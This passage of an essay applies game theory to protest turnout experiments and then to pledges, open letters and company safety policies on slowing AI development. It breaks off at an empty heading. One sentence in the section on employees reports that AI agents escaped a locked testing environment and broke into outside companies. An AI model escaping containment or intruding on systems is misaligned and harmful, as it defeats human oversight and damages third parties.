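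The remaining explanation is that students march partly to show their friends how committed they are. Marching shows that Anna is among the most committed 3 percent if 3 percent of students march, but only that she is in the more committed half if half of them do. Cantoni and colleagues found that students who marched after guessing too high and hearing the true figure had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than marchers who had not heard it. This would be expected if they wanted to impress their friends, but the comparison is between 18 marchers and 11.

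The evidence about students' friends does count against a different explanation, based on Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, in which Ben's eagerness to revolt makes Anna distrust the revolution. If students had reacted that way, the moderates would have stayed home when they expected a larger crowd. In Hong Kong, those who did so seem to have been students with more radical friends.

Cantoni and colleagues expect people to respond in the opposite way where protest is illegal, as in North Korea, and in uprisings that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. If the police attack every march, a larger crowd no longer makes an attack more likely, and Anna's risk in the example falls from 1 percent in the crowd of 50,000 to 0.4 percent in the crowd of 500,000. If one uprising will decide the outcome, people have no reason to stop at a march just large enough to keep the movement alive until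 next year. The wish to impress friends can also draw people to a large protest. Although joining earns Anna little honour when most people are already in the street, staying home marks her as one of the few who wouldn't go.

Real uprisings can fall on both sides of this line. Cantoni and colleagues liken the July marches to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, because both followed a regular schedule. But they name Eastern Europe before 1989 as a place where larger protests would probably have seemed safer. People in Leipzig could wait for the next Monday, as students in Hong Kong could wait for the next July, but people in Leipzig faced a much more dangerous government. We can't tell from Cantoni and colleagues' conditions which of these would have mattered more.

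### Rival rallies in Germany

In *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019) studied both sides of a political conflict. The right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) held rallies in Berlin in May 2018 and in Erfurt in May 2019, and left-wing groups organised a counter-rally each time. A few days beforehand, the researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 897 people who sympathised with the AfD rallies and 567 who sympathised with the counter-rallies.

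The researchers had collected forecasts of turnout from police, organisers, journalists and academics. For each side, they showed every participant either a high or a low forecast, chosen at random. The high forecast was 10,000 and the low one 5,000 in Berlin, compared with 3,000 and 1,000 in Erfurt. Because everyone saw forecasts, the researchers could compare people who saw a high one with people who saw a low one, without dividing them by their earlier guesses.

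AfD supporters who saw the high forecast for their own rally were 6.1 percentage points less likely to say they would certainly attend. Counter-rally supporters who saw the high forecast for theirs were 5.8 points more likely to say so. These changes are substantial, since about 41 percent of the AfD supporters and 24 percent of their opponents planned to go. The forecast for the opposing side had no reliable effect on either group.

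People in the same city, under the same laws and police, responded in opposite ways to the same kind of news. Repression alone therefore can't determine whether protest is a game of complements or substitutes. In the published version, *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (2021), Hager, Hensel and colleagues argue that people on the left had stronger social motives. They were more closely connected to their movement and enjoyed protests more. They could also expect most of society to approve of them, while AfD supporters could expect disapproval, and a larger rally would make both reactions more likely.

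This is plausible, but it rests on only two movements, which differed in other ways too. The AfD called the rallies and the left responded. As the 2019 paper acknowledges, people who want to change something may care more about results than people who protest against them, whether they are on the left or the right. Settling this would take an experiment in which the left called the rally and the right responded.

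The experiments also mostly measured what people said they would do. The researchers offered a chance to win a €50 voucher to anyone who sent a photograph from the rally, but only 3 percent of the Berlin participants sent one, and nobody did in Erfurt. The few photographs show the same pattern as the stated intentions, with people on the left sending more and people on the right sending fewer when they expected their own side to be large.

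Even if we take the intentions at face value, the left-wing supporters may not have been in an assurance game about stopping the AfD. Someone who goes because 10,000 people make a better street party than 5,000 needs others to come, but she doesn't have to believe that the rally will achieve anything. She might go even if she knew that the AfD was certain to fail without her help. To keep her home, a divider would have to spoil the party, because persuading her that the cause was hopeless wouldn't work.

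The German data also show that comparing people's stated expectations with their plans can be misleading. On both sides, people who had expected their own side's rally to be large before they saw the forecasts were more likely to say afterwards that they would go. When the researchers changed AfD supporters' expectations, they found the opposite relationship. People who are keen to go may assume that others are too.

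### Canvassers and climate marchers

*Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) had a better measure of what people did. The researchers worked with a major party in a western European country before a national election. The party emailed its supporters a survey about the campaign, and the 1,411 people who answered did not know they were in an experiment. Half of them learned that 37 percent of party members planned to canvass door to door. The median guess had been 10 percent.

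Supporters who heard the figure planned to canvass for about one day less, from an average of just over four. Canvassers recorded each door in the party's smartphone app, and those who had heard the figure knocked on an average of 13.4 fewer doors. This 38 percent fall just misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The share of people who canvassed at all did not change reliably, so the figure mainly led people to canvass less rather than not at all.

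The fall came from people with weak ties to the party, such as those who had joined recently or had never canvassed before. People with strong ties showed no consistent change. The party had been sending messages that everybody was canvassing, hoping to bring out more volunteers, but these messages may have discouraged the newcomers it most needed to persuade.

In a separate survey, the researchers asked 150 activists from various parties what they would do if they learned that others were working harder. Thirty-five percent said they would do less and 18 percent said they would do more. Of those who said they would do less, 79 percent gave reasons the researchers classed as free riding.

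This result doesn't fit a plain prisoner's dilemma, in which news about others would change nothing. For the news to reduce a canvasser's effort, she must think that her own work matters less once others have done theirs, or feel obliged to do only as much as is needed. If she thinks her work matters less, it can't be because the party had run out of doors to knock on, since its volunteers reached only 1.65 percent of the country's households. Canvassing is also safe, so the experiment leaves out the fear that might make a protester want others to join her.

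*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) adapted the Hong Kong design to the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. The researchers chose this strike partly because its organisers, a youth movement, had explicitly invited adults for the first time, so most adults had little experience to go on. A survey company recruited adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, whether or not they supported the movement. In each city, about a third of participants said they planned or probably planned to go. A randomly chosen two-thirds of all participants then learned the exact figure for their city.

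Of the 1,510 people who completed all three surveys, 11 percent said they had taken part in their own city. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues estimate that when a person expected turnout to be one percentage point higher, her own chance of taking part fell by 0.67 points. Someone who expected 25 percent of the others to go, rather than 20 percent, would be about 3.4 points less likely to join them. The estimate can hold only for modest changes, because a 17-point rise in expected turnout would push an average person's chance below zero.

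This experiment, with about 166 participants, provides more evidence than the one in Hong Kong, but its measurements are weaker in some ways. The researchers did not pay people for accurate guesses because they worried that payment would signal distrust. A technical problem delayed the last survey until December, so people had to report what they had done more than two months earlier. The researchers also counted the roughly 3 percent of the sample who attended a climate protest elsewhere as not having taken part. If some of these people went to a smaller protest nearby because they expected a huge crowd in Berlin, they avoided the crowd but did not leave the protesting to others.

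Perino suggests a similar motive in Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023). He says some people dislike large crowds and packed trains, while others, he thinks, stay home because the protest will attract enough attention without them. A government can use the dislike of crowds by making a large march as uncomfortable as possible, but it can do little with the belief that others will manage except encourage it.

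Perino advises organisers not to exaggerate how many people they expect. To discourage protest in the same population, a ruler could predict an enormous crowd, though against the German left he would want to predict a small one. In Hong Kong, organisers' counts of the July marches were consistently higher than independent estimates, and police counts were lower. Those counts came after the marches, when a large number made the movement look strong. If each side had issued its numbers as forecasts, they might have helped the other side, at least among students like those in the experiment.

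A public forecast is a poor way to discourage protest, though, because it reaches both people who underestimated the crowd and people who overestimated it. In Hong Kong, the effects on the two groups nearly cancelled out. The researchers' estimates imply that telling all 1,234 students the true figure would have kept about 18 of them home and brought about 23 out. A ruler would do better to tell only the people who underestimated the crowd, but he would have to know what each person expected.

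### Friends and strangers

Other researchers have found that people do draw one another into protests. Cantoni and colleagues cite work by Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, who found that the spread of an online social network increased protest turnout in Russia. They also cite González, who found that students in Chile were more likely to protest when their peers did, and Manacorda and Tesei, who found that mobile phones increased protest turnout in Africa. In Hong Kong, according to Hager and colleagues, Bursztyn and his co-authors found that people with stronger networks of friends stayed politically active for longer.

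These findings need not conflict with the experiments, because a social network or a protesting friend affects more than the turnout people expect. People also learn from them when and where to meet, and may come to believe that the government is worse than they thought. Suppose a new network raises turnout in a city by four points because people learn the time and place, and lowers it by one point because they expect a larger crowd. Turnout then rises by three points, even though people are treating one another's participation as a substitute for their own. Cantoni and colleagues make this objection to the studies from Russia, Chile and Africa, which estimate the combined effect.

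A friend who marches can also give Anna a lift, stand beside her if the police charge, and be disappointed in her if she stays home, however many strangers come. If Ben is her friend, she may be more willing to go when he goes and less willing when she hears that 10,000 other people will be there. The results in Hong Kong fit this. Students who expected a close friend to march responded more strongly to the figure of 17 percent than other students did, probably because more of them were undecided. They already knew what their friends would do, so the new information was about everyone else.

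The experiments isolate what people believe about turnout, so they leave out the ways people usually learn about it. A percentage in an email doesn't make anyone feel obliged to go. A student who heard that nine of the ten people in her seminar were going would also learn that those nine might notice her absence. The experiments show how people respond when they learn that strangers will act, which is useful for understanding a large revolt, but they can't show what happens when a movement grows by having each participant bring a friend.

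If friends bring people out and large numbers of strangers make them feel unnecessary, a ruler who wants to divide his opponents gains more by breaking up congregations, clubs and seminar groups than by hiding how many people oppose him. The behavior of the canvassers with strong ties to their party suggests the same, since learning that others were working hard did not consistently make them stop.

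### From a march to an uprising

In these experiments, expecting more people to protest made some people less willing to join but made the German left more willing, so neither effect is universal. A fall in participation also does not prove that protest is a prisoner's dilemma.

The experiments are a weaker guide to attempts to overthrow a government, because none of the participants was taking part in one. In the standard global game, a larger crowd makes a person more willing to join because it raises her chance of earning the reward for having taken part in a success. But the Communist Party was not going to fall on 1 July 2016, whether 5 or 17 percent of the students marched. News about turnout could hardly change a student's chance of having helped to bring it down, so the model's main reason for joining was absent. The researchers measured the crowd's other effects, including those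 on the police and on what a student's friends would think of her.

The risks were also small. Police in Hong Kong had used batons and tear gas on earlier protesters, and students knew the army might do worse, but the government usually allowed the July marches. German authorities protect the right to demonstrate. A protester in little danger gains little from the safety of a crowd, so she will decide whether to go for other reasons. Someone who risks ten years in prison may care far more about whether the crowd is large enough to make her hard to catch.

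The experiments also changed people's expectations only slightly. Students in Hong Kong who had guessed too low raised their estimate of the share of others who would march from about 6 percent to about 13 percent after hearing the true figure. Someone deciding whether to join an uprising may need to know whether it will attract 5 percent of the city or 50 percent. Cantoni and colleagues accept that even at the march they studied, the effect might have differed or reversed at another level of turnout.

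Running the same experiment before an uprising would be difficult and possibly dangerous. People would have to tell researchers that they planned to commit a serious crime, then report afterwards whether they had done it. Their answers would be valuable to the police. The students in Hong Kong concealed their support for violence when researchers asked them directly, even though they could still say openly that they wanted independence.

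## 2018–2021: a model in which one revolt contains both games

The students in Hong Kong became less willing to march when they expected a larger crowd, but most models of revolution assume people become more willing. In Shadmehr's model, circulated in 2018 and published in 2021, people with a single motive can react in either way. Nobody gets a special reward for taking part, and Anna joins only because she might be pivotal.

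With two people, the model produces an assurance game or a chicken game, as long as each would gain more from the ruler's fall than they would lose by joining. It is an assurance game if overthrowing him takes both Anna and Ben, since Anna then wants to join only if Ben does. If either could do it alone, it is a chicken game, and she wants to join only if Ben stays home. In a larger group, such as the 25 people of whom 13 must rise, the same person can be in either position, depending on how many others she expects to join.

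### Ten other people

Suppose Anna is one of eleven people, and the revolt succeeds if at least four of them join. She is pivotal if exactly three of the other ten join. If each of the ten joins independently with probability *p*, her chance of being pivotal is 120 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to pick three people out of ten. More generally, if there are *N* others and she is pivotal when exactly a fraction *q* of them join, her chance of being pivotal is proportional to *p*^(*qN*) × (1 − *p*)^((1 − *q*)*N*). This chance rises with *p* until *p* equals *q*, then falls.

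| Chance that each of the others joins | Anna's chance of being pivotal if the revolt needs three others | If it needs seven others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | Below 0.1% |
| 30% | 27% | 1% |
| 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 60% | 4% | 21% |
| 70% | 1% | 27% |
| 90% | Below 0.1% | 6% |

When expected participation rises from 30 to 50 percent, her chance of being pivotal falls from 27 to 12 percent if the revolt needs three others, but rises from 1 to 12 percent if it needs seven. If success is worth 100 to her and she loses 20 by joining, she joins when that chance is above 20 percent. So if the revolt needs three others, she joins when she expects 30 percent participation and stays home when she expects 60 percent, but if it needs seven, she stays home at 30 percent and joins at 60.

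A march that only has to keep a movement alive until next year needs few people, so someone who expects an ordinary crowd may think it will succeed without her. Overthrowing a strong regime takes many more, so someone who expects the same crowd may think it will fall short. Modest aims therefore tend to produce free riding, and ambitious ones a coordination problem. But the table also shows that *q* alone doesn't determine which problem arises, because even when the revolt needs only three others, Anna becomes more willing to join as her estimate rises from 10 to 30 percent.

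### The danger people will accept

In the full model, *p* depends on the cost of joining. As in the standard global game, costs have a common and a personal part, and people join if their cost is below some cut-off. If Anna's cost is exactly at the cut-off and she knows nothing else about the common part, she again thinks every turnout is equally likely, from none of the other ten to all of them. She is pivotal at only one of these eleven turnouts, so her chance of being pivotal is one in eleven, whether the revolt needs three others or seven.

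With *N* others, the chance is 1/(*N* + 1). If the ruler's fall is worth *u*(*N*) to her, the most danger she will accept is therefore *u*(*N*)/(*N* + 1). A selfish person's *u*(*N*) doesn't grow with the population, so in a large society she will accept almost no danger, as Tullock argued.

But suppose that Anna values each fellow citizen's gain at a thousandth of her own. If ten million people would each value the ruler's fall at $1 million, *u*(*N*) is about $10 billion, and she will accept a cost of about $1,000, the same as the cost of the danger in the earlier version of Tullock's example. The size of the population makes no difference to this figure, as in the calculation that supported Tännsjö's argument. That calculation assumed that every turnout was equally likely. Shadmehr instead derives this belief from what people know about their costs, and only for people at the cut-off.

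Shadmehr finds this kind of concern in a sermon by Abraham Keteltas, who told Americans in 1777 that they were contending for "the happiness of millions yet unborn". The concern must grow in proportion to the population. If it grew only with the square root of the population, nobody in a very large society would accept any danger, and if it grew faster than the population, everyone would revolt.

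The result also depends on everybody's participation being equally useful. A general whose troops can decide the outcome is pivotal far more often than one time in *N* + 1. People's costs must also have a common component. If they were independent, people in a large society could predict turnout almost exactly, and Anna would nearly always know that she wasn't pivotal.

A single cut-off can describe who revolts only if personal costs also vary enough. Shadmehr plots an example in which the revolt needs 75 percent of the population. In dollars, the cut-off is $1,000 and the personal part of the cost has a standard deviation of $250. If Anna's cost is only $100, she infers that nearly everyone's cost is low and that far more than 75 percent will join. Joining is then worth only about $17 to her, so she stays home and free rides, as do others with very low costs, while people with a cost of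 $800 join. If the standard deviation is $400, her low cost reveals less about other people's costs. Joining is then worth about $360 to her, so she joins.

### Where one game gives way to the other

At the cut-off, Anna thinks every turnout equally likely. If she learns that everyone else has become a little bolder, she thinks large turnouts more likely and small ones less likely, so she is more likely to be pivotal if *q* is high and less likely if *q* is low. When personal costs follow a bell curve, the dividing line between high and low *q* is one half. If the others' cut-off rises by a fifth of a standard deviation of personal costs, her chance of being pivotal falls by about 12 percent when the revolt needs 30 percent of a large population, and rises by about 9 percent when it needs 70 percent.

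For other distributions of personal cost, the line is at the share of people whose cost is below the most common one. If that share is 15 percent, revolts that need more than 15 percent of the population are mainly coordination problems. The shape of the distribution matters because few uprisings bring out half a country. Shadmehr gives the months before the Iranian revolution of 1979 as an example of a high threshold. If costs followed a symmetrical bell curve, that threshold would have had to exceed half of the relevant population. So either costs were lopsided or that population included only people who might have considered joining.

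A person can also have more than one motive. Suppose the revolt needs 30 percent of the population, and Anna would accept a cost of $1,000 out of concern for others. If having taken part in a success is also worth more than about $1,500 to her, a larger expected crowd makes her more willing to join, despite the low threshold. Hager and colleagues found opposite reactions at rival German rallies in the same city. The left-wing supporters may have cared more about being part of a successful rally, or the two sides may have differed in how many people they thought they needed.

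### Why a stronger regime might fall more easily

Suppose the ruler's fall is worth 10 to Anna and 10 to Ben, and joining the revolt costs each of them 5. If overthrowing the ruler takes both of them, there is an equilibrium in which both join and the ruler is certain to fall. If either could do it alone and they can't settle who will, there is an equilibrium in which each joins half the time and the ruler survives a quarter of the time. Here the ruler's weakness helps him because each can leave the revolt to the other. But if it takes both, the ruler may also survive because each expects the other to stay home.

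This effect does not occur in Shadmehr's large society when people know nothing about the common part of the cost, because the cut-off is then *u*(*N*)/(*N* + 1) for every *q*. The same people therefore join, and a regime that can withstand more of them is safer. But if people start with some idea of the common cost, a higher threshold can make the regime more likely to fall.

The next table sets *u*(*N*)/(*N* + 1) at $1,000. At that scale, the common cost in Shadmehr's example averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the personal part has a standard deviation of $600. The last column uses the same equations with an average common cost of $1,000.

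| Share of the population the revolt needs | Highest cost people accept, average common cost zero | Chance the regime falls, average common cost zero | Chance the regime falls, average common cost $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1,152 | 84% | 51% |
| 70% | $1,334 | 85% | 44% |
| 80% | $1,647 | 87% | 33% |

When the average cost is zero, someone with a cost above $1,000 assumes that most people have lower costs and will join. The more people the revolt needs, the more likely it is to need her too. When the average cost is $1,000, she assumes she is fairly typical and expects only about half the population to join, so she thinks the revolt is unlikely to reach a threshold of 80 percent.

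Strength therefore hurts the regime here only when people expect to lose little by revolting. An average of zero means that half the time the typical citizen would enjoy revolting even with no hope of success, which is true of few dictatorships. Even then, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 percent adds only three percentage points to the chance that the regime falls.

Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2021), in *The Difficulty of Easy Projects*, find a similar effect for any collective good that needs a minimum number of contributors. If the good is valuable enough, requiring more contributors makes success more likely for standard distributions of costs. The exception is when very high costs are even more common than in the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with frequent extreme values. They suggest that a government grant can make a valuable project less likely to succeed. Foreign aid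 to rebels might have the same effect if it reduced the number of people the revolt needed without making it safer to join.

### What a ruler wants people to expect

When a revolt needs few people, a ruler gains if his opponents believe that many will come, because each can then leave it to the others. When it needs many, he gains if they believe that few will come. In the group of eleven, a rumour that raises Anna's estimate from 30 to 60 percent keeps her home if the revolt needs three others. If the ruler has misjudged and the revolt actually needs seven, the same rumour leads her to join.

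Her estimate also depends on what she believed before. If the revolt needs three others and she expects 60 percent of them to come, a ruler who convinces her that only 30 percent will come helps the revolt, but convincing her that only 10 percent will come keeps her home. A ruler who doesn't know the threshold does best to convince people that almost nobody will come, since this discourages Anna in both cases. Persuading her that almost everyone will come would also work, but it could bring out people who want to share in a success or would be ashamed to miss one.

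He could also try to keep his opponents from learning how strong he is. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, studied such uncertainty in an experiment with pairs of players. Each player could contribute 0, 5 or 10 units of experimental money, and each received 15 if their combined contributions reached a threshold. The threshold was equally likely to be 10, which one player could meet alone, or 20, which required both players to contribute all 10 of their units.

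If a player knows that the threshold is 20 and that her partner will give 10, she does best to give 10 too. She ends up with 15, compared with 10 if she gives nothing. If the threshold might be either 10 or 20, giving 10 still leaves her with 15, but giving nothing leaves her with 17.5 on average. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore gives her a reason to free-ride even when she is sure her partner will contribute.

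When players could learn nothing about the threshold, pairs met it 27 percent of the time. Stangenberg and Xu then let players buy a private signal that was right nine times in ten, and success rose to 39 percent. It rose to 50 percent when each player could also see whether the other had bought a signal, but not what it showed. When both players bought a signal, they succeeded 54 percent of the time if they couldn't see each other's purchase and 69 percent if they could.

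A ruler may therefore gain by hiding both his weaknesses and which of his opponents are studying them. But players didn't know the threshold for certain in any of the main treatments, so we can't tell how many of the failures uncertainty caused. There were also only two players, so each had far more influence than a citizen has in a revolt.

### The march of 2016

The Hong Kong march of 1 July 2016 had modest aims, so Shadmehr's model predicts the free riding that the experiment seemed to find. But Shadmehr built the model partly to explain this result, so the fit is not an independent test. A direct test would be to ask people how many protesters they think the march needs and how many they expect, then see whether news of a larger crowd discourages mainly those who expected more than the march needs.

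Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, question whether the experiment shows free riding. Cantoni and colleagues paid students for a guess within two percentage points of the truth. A student has the best chance of being paid if she names roughly the figure she thinks most likely, which can differ from the average of all the figures she thinks possible.

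Canen and Chakraborty give the example of a student whose best guess is a turnout of 14.2 percent but whose average expectation is 27.3 percent, because she thinks much larger turnouts are possible. If she hears that the true figure is 17 percent, her guess rises but her average falls. If she then stays home, she seems to be reacting to a larger expected crowd, although on average she now expects a smaller one. They fitted belief distributions to the students' answers and estimated that for over a third of students, the guess and the average moved in opposite directions. A later version, *Belief elicitation in political protest experiments* (2023), shows when such a reversal can change the sign of the effect.

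This objection most weakens the results for students who guessed too low. If a student guesses too high, say 25 percent, and also thinks much larger turnouts are possible, her average is above 25 percent, so both her guess and her average fall when she hears 17 percent. Students who had guessed too high became more likely to march, and they provided the stronger evidence of free riding. Canen and Chakraborty show that the experiment's conclusion depends on the shape of students' beliefs, which the researchers didn't measure, but they don't claim to have overturned the experiment.

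In Shadmehr's model, Anna's chance of being pivotal depends on how likely she thinks turnout is to fall very close to the threshold, which her average estimate doesn't fully capture. News that convinces her turnout will be near 17 percent can make her more willing to march if she thinks the march needs 17 percent and less willing if she thinks it needs 40 percent, whether the news raises or lowers her average estimate.

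### Waiting for the next protest

Citizens in Shadmehr's model have only one chance to revolt, but people in Hong Kong could march again the next July. In *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles*, Gieczewski and Kocak (2023) model people who also care about one another and want to be pivotal, but who have several chances to protest. The probability of success rises smoothly with turnout. People are more willing to join a larger crowd if each additional protester raises that probability by more than the one before, and less willing if each raises it by less. Gieczewski and Kocak concentrate on the first case, which suits regimes that only a very large crowd can overthrow.

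Another chance to protest can make people worse off even when they all want the same thing. Suppose a protest succeeds only if both Anna and Ben join. Each loses 1 by joining and gains 5 if the protest succeeds, but neither is quite sure how much the other expects to gain. Gieczewski and Kocak show that each then acts as if the other were equally likely to join or stay home. If this is their only chance, joining gives Anna 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 on average, so she joins. Ben does too, and each ends up with 4.

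Now suppose they can try again next year, and each values next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's. If they don't succeed today, they expect to succeed next year, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 now. Joining today gives Anna even chances of 5 and 3.6, less the cost of 1, for an average of 3.3. Staying home is worth 3.6, so both wait, which leaves them worse off than if they had only one chance.

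With more chances, people may protest in waves even if nothing about the government changes. Gieczewski and Kocak give an example with six opportunities in which a full protest has a 50 percent chance of success. People protest at the sixth opportunity because there won't be another. They skip the fifth because the sixth is so close, but protest at the fourth because the next protest is two periods away. They skip the third and second and protest at the first. The published version, *Collective procrastination and protest cycles* (2025), describes potential protests as crowding each other out.

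A ruler can exploit this by promising an election or leaving next year's march legal, since both make it less urgent to act today. Threatening his opponents' future can make it more urgent. A new repressive law, for example, makes protest more dangerous, but it also makes life under the government worse and may remove later chances to resist.

### The protests of 2019

Gieczewski and Kocak think this explains the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, when as many as two million people marched. The protests began after the government proposed to allow extradition to mainland China. Those of 2003 and 2014 had also begun with proposals that had not yet affected anyone. People had known for years that Hong Kong's special status was due to end in 2047, but they turned out in the largest numbers when they thought they might lose it much sooner. The protests also grew after police used violence, and Gieczewski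 and Kocak think protesters took the violence as a sign that worse was coming.

Shadmehr's model is consistent with such a large turnout if people thought only an enormous crowd would make the government yield. In that case, news of large crowds would have brought out more people. But two million was a little over a quarter of the city's population, and if success required about that many and personal costs followed a symmetrical bell curve, the model would predict free riding. Nobody can tell from crowd sizes which case applied, because the value of winning, the danger and the expected turnout all changed at once.

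Gieczewski and Kocak argue that private benefits could explain the marches only if those benefits suddenly grew, protest became less dangerous or the regime became weaker. They doubt that private benefits could account for millions of marchers, and the government was taking a harder line. But they acknowledge that a form of "pleasure in agency" would produce similar results if people took more pride in a victory that did more good. The threat of extradition would then have brought people out even if none of them thought they might be pivotal, and news that others were marching would have encouraged them whatever the success threshold was.

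## 2019–2026: people who say they will act against AI development if others do

Some people who want AI development to slow down are outsiders who might march against it, while others work for or run the companies that build it. People in both groups have promised to act if others do. Someone in an assurance game would make that promise sincerely, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma might also make it, because he gains if it persuades others to act, and he can then break it.

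### What makes a cautious company race

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all then worked at OpenAI, asked when competing AI companies would cut corners on safety. In their model, a company cooperates by keeping its safety spending at an acceptable level, and it can still compete in every other way. It is more willing to cooperate if it trusts its rival to do the same, gains more from shared caution, loses more if nobody is careful, loses less by being careful alone, and gains less by exploiting a careful rival.

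Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. They split it equally if both are cautious or both race, but a company that races against a cautious rival gets 80. The chance of a disaster is 2 percent if both are cautious, 12 percent if one races and 17 percent if both race. The game a company is in then depends on how much it would lose in a disaster.

| Company's loss in a disaster | Its gain from caution if the rival races | Its gain from caution if the rival is cautious | Game |
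|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −20 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | −10 | +10 | Assurance game |
| 700 | +5 | +40 | Privileged game |

A company that would lose 400 is cautious if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be cautious. A company that would lose 200 will race even if it trusts its rival completely, so it will be cautious only if somebody changes its payoffs. A fine of 15 for racing would put it in an assurance game, and a fine above 20 would make caution its better choice whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues note more generally that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but some remedies for a stag hunt, such as trust, don't solve a prisoner's dilemma.

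They also note that companies in a long race can retaliate against one another, which makes even a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. But if AI begins to improve very quickly, the companies may get only one chance to cooperate. The analysis assumes that being first is a real advantage and that companies care only about profit, an assumption the writers regard as a worst case.

### A march that needs 100,000 promises

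In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any human, with anything like current methods. On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a web page linked to the book, people can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty against building one. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. The organisers explain that marches "can send the wrong message if they're small". If they reach that number, they will set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. Otherwise they will try something else. At the end of May 2026 the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1 percent of the target.

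The marchers would pay for travel and give up their time, but a treaty would equally protect people who stayed home. The pledge addresses a different worry, that almost nobody else will turn up. *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* presents the pledge as a version of Kickstarter, the website that charges a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding target. Unlike Kickstarter, which has its backers' card details, the organisers of the march have to rely on people keeping their promises.

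Suppose Anna would march only if she expected a crowd of at least 80,000, and she thinks three in ten of the people who pledge to march won't show up. When 100,000 people have pledged, she expects a crowd of 70,000, so she stays home too. Anyone can check how many people have pledged, but not how many will come. Even a free rider has a reason to pledge, since his pledge makes the march more likely and nobody can make him go.

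Signing takes so little effort that free riding is a poor explanation for the low number of signatures. More likely, few people had heard of the pledge or few wanted to march. The page also showed that 1,896 people had asked only for news. Some of them may live too far from Washington to go.

*You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal for a march on 11 July 2026, argued that if everyone who worries about their reputation stays home, nobody will be left to say in public what they believe in private. It told readers that their attendance would make a difference, and did not make this depend on how many others came. This suits an audience inclined to leave protest to others. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues found that inclination in many adults at the time of the 2019 climate strike.

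### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. A week later, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

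IFP, an American think tank, finds three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. The signatories did not promise to stop work, so they gave up little by signing, and outsiders had no promise to check. If the letter slowed development, everyone would share the result, whether or not they had signed.

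OpenAI supported the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to help develop the tools alongside other labs. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say this. In the example above, two companies that would each lose 200 in a disaster each get 46 if both are cautious and 16 if both race. Both would support a law requiring caution, though both would race without one. A company in an assurance game would also welcome the law, because it would no longer have to guess what its rival would do.

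We therefore can't tell from support for binding rules which of the two games a company is in. The letter may still have helped people in an assurance game by showing employees of one company how many people at rival companies shared their concern.

### A company's promises about its rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made part of its safety policy conditional on what other developers do. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the change.

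An appendix commits Anthropic to delay if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their precautions and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay. The appendix doesn't commit Anthropic to any delay when several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. Version 3.4, published in July, kept an appendix on competitors.

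Anthropic would bear the losses from a delay, and the rest of the world, including its rivals, would share the benefit. Its promise to delay if it has a large lead is the easier one to keep, because no rival would be close enough to overtake it. Its promise to match careful rivals is a better test, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would most like to race when its rivals are careful. But this promise applies only if all its rivals are careful, as in Sen's assurance game, where each player cooperates only if everyone else does. If Anthropic had four rivals and each was independently 80 percent likely to be careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only 41 percent. Anthropic also decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

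*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that even under the earlier promise, Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

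Even a frightened company can be in an assurance game if it believes that pausing alone makes the world less safe. Suppose the chance of disaster is 12 percent when a reckless company races alone, and a careful company that joins the race lowers it to 11 percent instead of raising it to 17. If the careful company would lose 700 in a disaster, being cautious alone leaves it 37 worse off than racing, whereas it would be 5 better off if joining raised the risk to 17 percent. It still prefers caution if its rival is cautious. The belief may be true, but it also suits a company that wants to keep developing AI, and Anthropic said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

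### Steps that did not wait for anyone

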